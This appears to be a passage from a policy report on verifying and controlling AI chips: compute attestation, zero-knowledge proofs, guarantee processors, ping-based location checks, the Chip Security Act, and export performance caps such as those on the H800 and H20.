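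Of all these arrangements, this one is the closest to escrow, because secret content enters a facility that the developer does not fully control. However, the developer supplies the records for a particular check and knows that it is happening, whereas the Clipper agencies held their keys permanently and used them without the caller's knowledge. Both sides could also wipe the machines afterwards. But a cluster that handled every leading developer's models would be a single, very valuable target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the information's sensitivity to that of nuclear weapons' locations, and suggests that protecting it could require new hardware or very strict security.

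*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) keeps the neutral cluster but avoids relying on the AI chips for evidence. It proposes placing a device on every cable between the data centre's AI hardware and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The developer would store the traffic and, when challenged, supply selected parts to the neutral cluster. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of selecting at least one of them.

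This design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the developer a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes. The design makes it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building through the cables, but it doesn't prevent the run itself. It also needs guards or cameras to ensure that the results don't leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for the device and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

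### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to do without the neutral cluster. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, and reveals nothing else about the data. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the secret data without disclosing it. Software turns the calculation into a very large set of equations. The proof must pass random checks on those equations, and a false result has only a negligible chance of passing, so the verifier does not have to trust the developer, the chip or the chip's maker.

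Proofs of training take a very long time to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, and the paper calls it impractical to prove their training step by step with current techniques.

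A proof takes less time to produce if it covers less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a common way of customising a finished model, where the developer trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Producing a proof took about 17 or 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the addition, and a laptop could check it in under a hundredth of a second. Such a proof could show that a company customised a model with approved data, but not how the original model was made.

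In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the developer proves a finished model's score on a test, and nothing about its training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so nobody can adjust the model to suit them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of the main operations, made on artificial data, for a text of 512 tokens (word fragments).

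Such a proof could support a claim that a model passed an evaluation. It cannot show how much computing was used to train the model, since two models with the same score may have been trained very differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, although it is among those treaties would need most.

### The guarantee processor

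In the 2025 flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") proposals, a guarantee processor sealed in with each AI chip does the checking. Petrie and Aarne favour putting this processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave, so that the owner cannot feed it a false version of that data. They think a modified network card could serve this purpose, because these cards already handle the traffic between servers and data centre operators can replace them.

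The processor could check the AI chip's calculations by repeating a random sample of them and comparing the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to match one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's total. The processor would also encrypt data sent to other enclosures so that nobody could read or change it on the way. They estimate that encrypting all the fast traffic between chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power.

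For verification, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see afterwards whether someone opened it. Enforcing rules is harder because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could break the seal and keep using the chip. The enclosure would therefore have to disable the chip before anyone reached the controls.

Some of this technology exists. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell sealed security devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But these devices are much smaller than an AI server and do not have to get rid of 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne thought that a $10 million to $100 million programme could produce a working system that might be ready to deploy in two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the guarantee processor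 would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has worked out how much it would slow the AI chip down.

### An example: staying under 10^26 FLOP

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model stayed below that threshold. It trained the model on 10,000 chips for 200 days, and each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, for a total of about 6.9 × 10^25 operations.

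In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a power cut first clears each chip's memory. The chip's guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets an operation counter to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log listing every session that could have influenced the data and how many operations each session had done. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for each session.

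The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the processors kept only a running total, B's total of 3,000 would already include A's 2,000, and A would add its 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes up about 28 bytes, so the log for 10,000 chips is only about 280 kilobytes.

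A file labelled "training data" might contain a half-trained model from an earlier run, so the guarantee processors hash any data that comes from outside. Either an auditor confirms where the data came from, or the system makes the developer wait before using it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 and a wait of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by chaining runs together.

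At the end, the processors can sign a short certificate or release the full log. The choice makes a large difference to what the verifier learns:

| Fact | Short certificate | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Hash identifying the model | Revealed | Revealed |
| Total was below 10^26 FLOP | Revealed | Revealed |
| Exact total | Hidden | Revealed |
| Number of chips and the work each did | Hidden | Revealed |
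| Hashes of outside data | Hidden | Revealed |
| Weights, training data and code | Hidden | Hidden |

Even the short certificate covers only one model. It does not rule out a larger run on the same chips a month later, or on chips elsewhere. To show that it had made no model above the limit, the developer would have to account for all of its chips' computing capacity, including time spent idle. The verifier would also need to know how many chips the developer owns, which no chip can prove.

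### What can still leak

If a rival knows how many chips a developer has, the exact computing total for a model suggests how long training took and how efficiently the chips ran. A yes-or-no answer about whether the total exceeds a single threshold reveals much less, but ten such answers, each about a different threshold, could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range.

Hashes can confirm a guess about a developer's data, because a verifier who has a copy of a particular dataset can hash it and see whether the result appears in the developer's records. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this, and the developer can disclose the number later if a check requires it. The timing of reports can also reveal information, because a certificate for a finished model shows roughly when training ended.

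A dishonest party could also deliberately send information through a channel that looks harmless. It might vary the tiny delays between messages or put coded information in a field that normally holds a random number. Cankaya and colleagues worry about this in both directions. Their device retimes both the traffic and the hashes sent to the verifier. It also fills such fields with random values that both sides help generate, so neither side can choose them. The device cannot remove messages that a developer's accomplices hide in the ordinary text of requests to an AI model.

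The guarantee processor carries a larger risk because it can access everything that enters or leaves the chip. If its software had a serious flaw, an attacker might obtain the model itself, not just a few facts about it. O'Gara and colleagues note that the risk of accidental disclosure grows with how much of a chip's internal state a monitor can read. A simple counter would expose less, but it could verify fewer facts about the workload.

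### Who chooses the questions?

A system built to report whether a run stayed under 10^26 FLOP could later report what data the developer used, or whether a model could help design weapons. The flexHEG proposals treat this flexibility as an advantage, because nobody can predict which facts future agreements will depend on. Critics of exceptional access have most reason to fear this same flexibility.

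Software updates would add new questions. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of a specified group of parties have signed it. The group might include several governments, and important changes could need more signatures than small ones. An update could also change who belongs to the group. That would let new members join an agreement, but it would also let the current signatories remove a safeguard.

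*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers making some powers permanently impossible, such as tracking a chip's location. That would require a bottom layer of software that nobody could correct, and a definition of "backdoor" precise enough for a machine to apply. It concludes that building the system only for verification, without forced updates, is probably the better protection. The owner could then refuse an update, and because each report shows which software version produced it, the verifier would know which claims to rely on.

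A right to refuse may offer little protection. Shavit says that refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit. A government could also require the new answers before it approved the next shipment of chips. O'Gara and colleagues, who cite the Clipper chip as a warning, recommend legal limits on what officials may ask for and who may see it. They would also restrict monitoring to the highest-risk hardware and notify owners of every disclosure. These are rules for institutions, and a chip could enforce only some of them.

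### The comparison with key escrow

An attestation key, like a key that signs licences, cannot decrypt anything, so a thief could not use it to read old records, as they could with Clipper's keys. But a thief could use it to forge reports. A chip owner with a stolen key could certify a forbidden run as a permitted one, or make an ordinary computer pass for a secure chip. A customer who believed the forged report might then send that computer a valuable model, so a stolen key can still put future content at risk.

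The verifier also has to trust whoever certifies the keys. It accepts a chip's signature because the maker listed the matching public key as genuine. If the maker listed a key that didn't belong to a real chip, perhaps under pressure from its government, the holder of that key could sign any report. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, but they are not yet practical for a large training run. For guarantee processors, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of genuine keys, so that anyone could compare the lists and notice an added key.

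## Can a location check show which country a chip is in and nothing more?

Location checks are closer to becoming law than any other mechanism researchers have proposed for AI chips. A US defence bill released on 8 December 2026 would require companies to track chips they export. The leading technical method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message and needs no information about the chip's workload.

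### How a ping limits the distance

GPS works badly for this purpose because its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, attackers can fake them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore proposed timing how long a chip takes to reply. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* found this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls.

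The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it would for attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled in that time.

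The chip can be no farther away than the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through glass fibre. A round trip of one millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km if the signal went through fibre, or within 150 km if it went through air. The larger figure is safer because a smuggler could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

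Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore, just across the border. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and light would need about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. Any valid reply that arrives sooner rules out China. It is harder to rule out China for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Even with a server in the same city, the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

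The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Light travels that distance and back in roughly half a millisecond, so the claim holds only if a server is close by and the network is fast. Such precision would matter in northern Vietnam, which borders China, but is unnecessary in southern Malaysia.

### Why a slow reply proves little

The check can prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A chip in Brazil could not reply fast enough to appear to be in Malaysia, although an owner could make a chip in Malaysia appear to be in Brazil by delaying its replies. A slow reply might come from a smuggled chip, a congested network or a cable that takes an indirect route.

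A smuggler would probably not let the chips respond to a location check at all. But legally held chips also fail to respond when they break down, sit in storage or run in data centres with no internet connection. Suppose a million exported chips take part and 1% of them fail to respond in a given month for innocent reasons. Those 10,000 chips would be about four times as many as the 2,400 in the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS described. Investigators would still have reason to look if 2,400 chips belonging to one buyer stopped responding on the same day.

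The check also relies on the chip's private key never leaving the chip, because it locates the key rather than the chip itself. An owner who extracted the key could keep it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. As with forged attestations, the owner would have to attack each chip separately.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips would pass every location check. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) describes internal documents from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over possible smuggling. The documents record $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, including dealings with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. They do not prove that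 any chips reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### What the server's operator learns

One ping reveals the chip's identity, its network address, the time and the chip's maximum distance from the server. With a year of daily pings from every chip, the server's operator could also count the chips at a data centre, see when new ones arrive and notice when the site loses power. Using several servers, the operator could narrow down each chip's location. If the operator also knew who had bought each chip, it would have a map of each company's computing capacity and know how fast that capacity was growing.

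The operator could limit this by testing less often and recording only whether each chip answered quickly enough. But chip owners would have to trust that the operator had discarded the exact response times.

A thief who stole these records would learn where the chips were but nothing about the data on them. An attacker who took over the servers could do more harm, by certifying smuggled chips as present or reporting honest owners' chips as missing. Neither attack could stop a chip from working, as long as the chip's software does nothing with pings except respond to them.

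### CSET's comparison of the methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined the alternatives in September 2026. In an interview that Tavenner (2026) published as *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, lists five categories:

- visits by inspectors
- inspections in which the owner mails in the chips
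- inspections by video
- software for managing an inventory
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and visits by inspectors meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

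The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and pings. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Inspections are still useful for following up a suspicious result, so CSET recommends using both.

CSET describes the cost of a location system as "feasible but non-trivial". According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus a firmware update that might cost less than $1 million. The Action Fund values the chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, so these sums are tiny by comparison, but they do not include the investigators who would have to follow up each alarm.

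CSET is less enthusiastic than many of the policy's supporters. It concludes that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

The report recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, then allowing the Bureau of Industry and Security to require whichever works best. It also calls for a single body to know where each chip should be and check that it is there, even after several resales. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The servers should belong to a third party certified by the bureau, to avoid conflicts of interest.

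A chipmaker that runs the servers has a conflict of interest, because it would be looking for evidence against its own customers. But one body holding all the records would give attackers a single target, and splitting the records among many companies would make it harder to trace smuggling through resales. A foreign buyer might also doubt the independence of a third party that needs U.S. government approval to operate.

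### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already runs a similar system, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor how their chips perform. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and assesses their location from the servers' operating data and communication delays.

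From 30 November 2026, Nvidia requires foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that Nvidia supplies the tool free. According to Radar Digital, the tool can verify the identity and location of equipment for the Bureau of Industry and Security's audits, and Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

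The requirement reaches cloud companies that deal openly with Nvidia, but a shell company that buys through a reseller has no reason to install the software. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Fleet Intelligence also bundles a location check with other monitoring. A ping needs only a signature and a time, but a tool for managing performance collects much more. The Action Fund argues that location data is less intrusive than the power and temperature readings that data centres already gather, and concedes that power readings could reveal when a company trains its models. This is a good argument for the ping, but it also suggests that customers have more to fear from Fleet Intelligence than from a ping alone.

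### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the defence bill includes the act and two other bills on chip exports. Nvidia and the White House had a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill, but support grew this time after senators questioned Huang about smuggling. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that the House could vote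 that week. The bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

Huizenga's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the scheme in detail, though negotiators may have changed parts of it before December. It would work as follows:

- **Deadlines.** The Secretary of Commerce would recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year.
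- **Coverage.** The rules would apply to advanced data-centre chips, and products containing them, that companies export or transfer abroad. The text does not direct the Secretary to apply them to chips in the United States.
- **Methods.** Each product would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. This could be a ping, a periodic inspection, a periodic declaration by a reliable company that it still controls the chips, or another method that the Secretary accepts.
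- **Reporting.** The rules could require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a check fails or they find signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs.
- **Records.** The Secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered product, and require anyone in the supply chain to supply the information.
- **Waiver.** The Secretary could waive the rules if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and harmed national security, and if existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

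Commerce could therefore carry out the law without requiring any company to use pings. The alternatives help data centres with no internet connection, but they create a loophole. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The smuggler in the Malaysian case fooled inspectors this way.

The text mentions a "trusted landmark server" but does not say who would run it. CSET recommends a certified third party, but Commerce would decide whether to follow that recommendation.

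### Is it another Clipper chip?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks the bill repeats Clipper's mistake of deliberately adding a weakness for the government's benefit. It warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where governments and armed forces keep their chips, or use the flaw to get in and disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years.

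The Center also doubts that the checks would work. Delay measurements are often unreliable for finding a precise position, and knowing that a server is in Singapore doesn't show whether it belongs to Google or to a Chinese shell company. The Center expects the mechanisms to need extra components and power, and warns that foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has focused on whether chip tracking is feasible. In July 2025, it and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026, it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

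The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a ping differs from Clipper because it needs a software update instead of a new chip, the software cannot read anyone's data, and companies would run the process openly, whereas Clipper relied on secret algorithms. The Fund adds that the industry is asking for proof that the system works at a global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

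It has become hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. By 2025, researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published a report based on an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives his account of the company's private reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. One supporter's memory of a private conversation is thin evidence on its own, but less than three weeks after the report, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for a class of customers. That does not prove that the software can resist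 a determined smuggler, which is harder than working on a cooperative cloud company's chips.

The objection about complexity is stronger. A chip that answers pings must accept messages from outside, and a bug in the code that handles them could let an attacker in. The risk is smaller than with a processor that watches all of a chip's traffic, because the code has only one simple task and the chip can already sign reports. The Center's concern about extra components does not apply to a software-only ping, and the June text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

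The Action Fund's reply is weaker on privacy. The Fund says companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let Commerce keep its own record of where every covered chip is and who is using it, including chips that had passed every check. The record would contain no messages or models, but it would show the computing capacity of companies and foreign governments, and a rival's spies would have good reason to steal it.

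### Could a reporting system become a kill switch?

A check that only reports a chip's location avoids the most serious danger Nvidia raises, that hackers could shut down hospitals or air-traffic systems. If the network fails, the chip keeps running and an official questions its honest owner. The government can still punish a suspected smuggler by refusing further exports or bringing charges, but people have to carry out those penalties, and they can hear the owner's side first.

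The June text does not guarantee that the system will stay this way. Its clause on kill switches and geofencing (stopping a device from working outside a permitted area) says only that the section does not "direct the Secretary to" require such mechanisms. This wording does not stop the Secretary from choosing to require them, although the Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Another clause preserves Commerce's other export powers.

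The same text would let the Secretary add "enhanced" mechanisms later. Commerce would study improvements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years, and could impose new requirements within two years of completing a study. If the bill became law in December 2026, this power could last until about the end of 2033. The original Senate bill required officials to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The June text drops that phrase, but the studies would have to cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", which could include a licence or a lock. The Secretary would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, which would discourage a crude kill switch but not rule one out.

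Some supporters want to go further than location checks. In 2025 Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill that would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In the November interview, Foster promised stricter legislation in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. If a chip had to pass a location check to get that licence, the ping would in effect become geofencing.

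Most of the technical work would already be done, because the maker could add the restriction through the same signed firmware updates that introduced the ping. Congress could make this harder by changing the clause to say that the Secretary "may not require" a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality. Commerce would then have to go back to Congress before using the act to add such a restriction to a location check.

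## Can fixed performance caps limit AI chips without any keys?

A fixed-function cap is a limit on speed or bandwidth that the maker sets during manufacture. No later message, update or key can change it, so nobody can tighten it after the sale. The chip runs slower than it otherwise could, but it has no licence to renew and no stop command, and it does not report its location or activity.

Fixed caps have also been tried commercially, unlike most other proposals for AI chips. Since 2022, Nvidia has designed several chips to fall just below American export thresholds and has sold many of them in China.

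### Limits in silicon, fuses and firmware

A limit is most permanent when it is built into the silicon. If designers leave out half of a chip's communication circuits, nobody can add them afterwards. But a separate design is expensive to develop and manufacture.

Makers can instead build one design and disable parts of it with eFuses, the same one-way fuses that Petrie would use to record spent licences. Chip companies already do this to sell partly faulty chips as cheaper models. The disabled circuits remain on the chip, so the buyer has to trust that the maker left no way to turn them on.

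A firmware limit is even cheaper, but it is not fixed. Software signed by the maker slows a chip that could otherwise run at full speed, and anyone with the maker's signing key can raise, lower or remove the limit. A speed test would not distinguish a chip limited to 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) by firmware from one limited to the same speed by a fuse.

The first American export rule on AI chips covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a data transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. A chip that could be returned to 600 GB/s by changing its settings would therefore still need an export licence. Nvidia said that nobody could program its first chip for this market to exceed the limit, which suggests that the cap was more permanent than an ordinary setting.

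### The A800 and H800 had slower links

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both a computing threshold and a data-transfer threshold of 600 GB/s, so a maker could comply by lowering either figure. Nvidia slowed the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on the same job. It cut the A100's interconnect speed from 600 GB/s to 400 to make the A800 for export, and the newer H100's from 900 GB/s to 400 to make the H800. Both export chips kept essentially all of their speed at the arithmetic used in AI.

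The best-known model trained on these chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. The model was competitive with leading American models of the time. To work around the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers overlapped communication with computation, limited how many servers would work on each word fragment, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 computing units (about 15%) to manage the traffic. The cap reduced performance, but DeepSeek could recover much of the loss through better software.

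Officials had already changed the rule by then. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau explained that it had found other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it controlled. It dropped the threshold for link speed and introduced two new measures:

- **Total processing performance** is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
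- **Performance density** is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau added it so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small chips.

The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with a performance of at least 4,800, or with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a performance of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The controls now covered the A800 and H800.

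### The H20 had slower arithmetic

Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, fell outside both tiers. It can do 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9, just below 3.2.

| Chip | Rule it was designed for | What Nvidia reduced | What stayed fast |
|---|---|---|---|
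| A800 | October 2022 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | AI arithmetic |
| H800 | October 2022 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s | AI arithmetic |
| H20 | October 2023 | AI arithmetic, to about 15% of the H100's | Links (900 GB/s) and memory |

The H20 had the full-speed links that the H800 lacked, because the new rule no longer limited them. Its memory was also faster than the H100's. A chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can produce text. The H20 was weak for training but good at running finished models, which became more important as developers built models that reason at length before answering.

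A performance cap on each chip also does not limit how many chips a customer can buy. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* described orders from three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. Counting only arithmetic speed, that many H20s would equal about 195,000 H100s.

The government then changed course several times. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and in July it said that it would grant one. That same month, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. The chip came under suspicion even though its performance cap needed no key. A buyer can measure how fast a chip runs, but cannot easily confirm that it has no hidden functions.

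### In 2026 the limit moved from speed to quantity

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for selling a much faster chip, the H200, to China. The H200 is an ordinary Nvidia product whose performance was not reduced for export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it well suited to large-scale training and cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy.

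The rule still has performance limits. The bureau will consider applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter has to state the speed of the links between chips, but the rule sets no maximum for it. Most of the other conditions concern the sale:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
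- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications before export. It can test a sample from each batch.

The laboratory check suits a fixed cap well because a chip that passes should perform the same way years later. If the limit were in firmware, the next update could remove it after the chip had passed.

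The rules may soon change again if the defence bill becomes law. New rules can stop future sales, but they cannot change the fixed cap on chips customers already own. An A800 sold in early 2023 still has 400 GB/s links, even though the government decided later that year that such chips were too powerful to export freely.

### RAND's Fixed Set

In January 2024, RAND's Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit in reply to the Commerce Department's request for ways to stop exported chips from working together in very large numbers. Under their "Fixed Set", a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips, and its connections to everything else are slow. A buyer could own thousands of these chips but could not easily combine them into one large training cluster.

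The idea relies on a real difference between training and most other work. O'Gara and colleagues see fast communication between chips as a good place for checks because they regard it as a key requirement for training the most advanced models. A hospital analysing scans rarely needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A chatbot can run on a small group of chips, and its text input and output use very little bandwidth.

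In the Commerce Department's example of up to 256 chips, the 1 GB/s limit on outside communication applies to the whole product or set, in at least one direction. Limiting one direction would be enough to slow joint training, since every group has to both send its own results and receive the others'. If only output were limited, the owner could still load large amounts of data quickly.

One set would still be powerful. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a set of 256 would do about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would take about 31 years to reach 10^26. With chips ten times faster, that would fall to just over three years, so a limit based on the number of chips becomes weaker with each generation of hardware.

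Some dangerous models need far fewer chips. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by several CNAS experts, points out that leading specialised models, such as those that predict protein sequences or guide robots, could be trained with tens to hundreds of chips. Many of these models could be trained within a single set. The department's stated aim was only to prevent the training of large general-purpose models.

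A Fixed Set may also need keys. A maker could seal the chips in a cabinet with one slow outside connection and rely on the cabinet to keep the owner from adding faster cables. The department's version would instead have the devices identify each other with private keys. A thief who extracted a key might be able to make an outside chip pass for a member of the set, but could not shut anything down or read other owners' data. Repairs are harder, because if a chip fails, either the set gets smaller or someone has to approve a replacement and be able to prove the approval is genuine.

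In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated limits built into the chips as speculative and limits on the surrounding network equipment as achievable much sooner.

### How much would 1 GB/s slow down training?

Suppose a developer owns several sets of 256 chips and wants to use them all to train one model with 70 billion weights. In the usual method, each set has a copy of the model and works on different data. At each step, every set computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. The sets then average their gradients and update their copies before starting the next step.

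At 2 bytes per number, the gradient for 70 billion weights is 140 GB. Sending it once over a single 1 GB/s link takes 140 seconds. If each set processes a million word fragments per step, the computing takes about four seconds, so the limit would leave the chips idle about 97% of the time and make this kind of training impractical.

If the limit applies to each chip instead of the whole set, the 256 chips could each send a small part of the gradient at the same time, and the transfer would take only about 0.55 seconds. The developer would lose some speed, but not enough to prevent the run. A 1 GB/s limit could therefore fail completely if the rule doesn't specify whether it covers each chip or the whole set.

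The developer could also communicate less often. If each set trained separately for 500 steps before combining its results with the others', the cost of the transfer would be spread over all 500:

| How often the sets combine results | One 1 GB/s link for the whole set | 1 GB/s for each of 256 chips |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 140 seconds per step | 0.55 seconds per step |
| After every 500 steps | 0.28 seconds per step | 0.001 seconds per step |

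With the stricter limit and 500 steps between exchanges, communication would add only about 7% to the four seconds of computing. These figures are for one transfer of the data. With many sets, the standard way of averaging sends almost twice as much data, which would raise the added time to about 14%.

### Can developers really communicate so rarely?

The copies of the model can drift apart. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, addresses this problem. It treats each set's total change over several hundred steps as one large adjustment, then averages those adjustments. Its first tests used small models and exchanged data every 500 steps.

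Progress since then has made bandwidth limits look weaker. In January 2025 Google researchers described a version of DiLoCo that sends the model in pieces while training continues and compresses the data heavily. It trained models of up to 4 billion weights to similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Another Google study that year found that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

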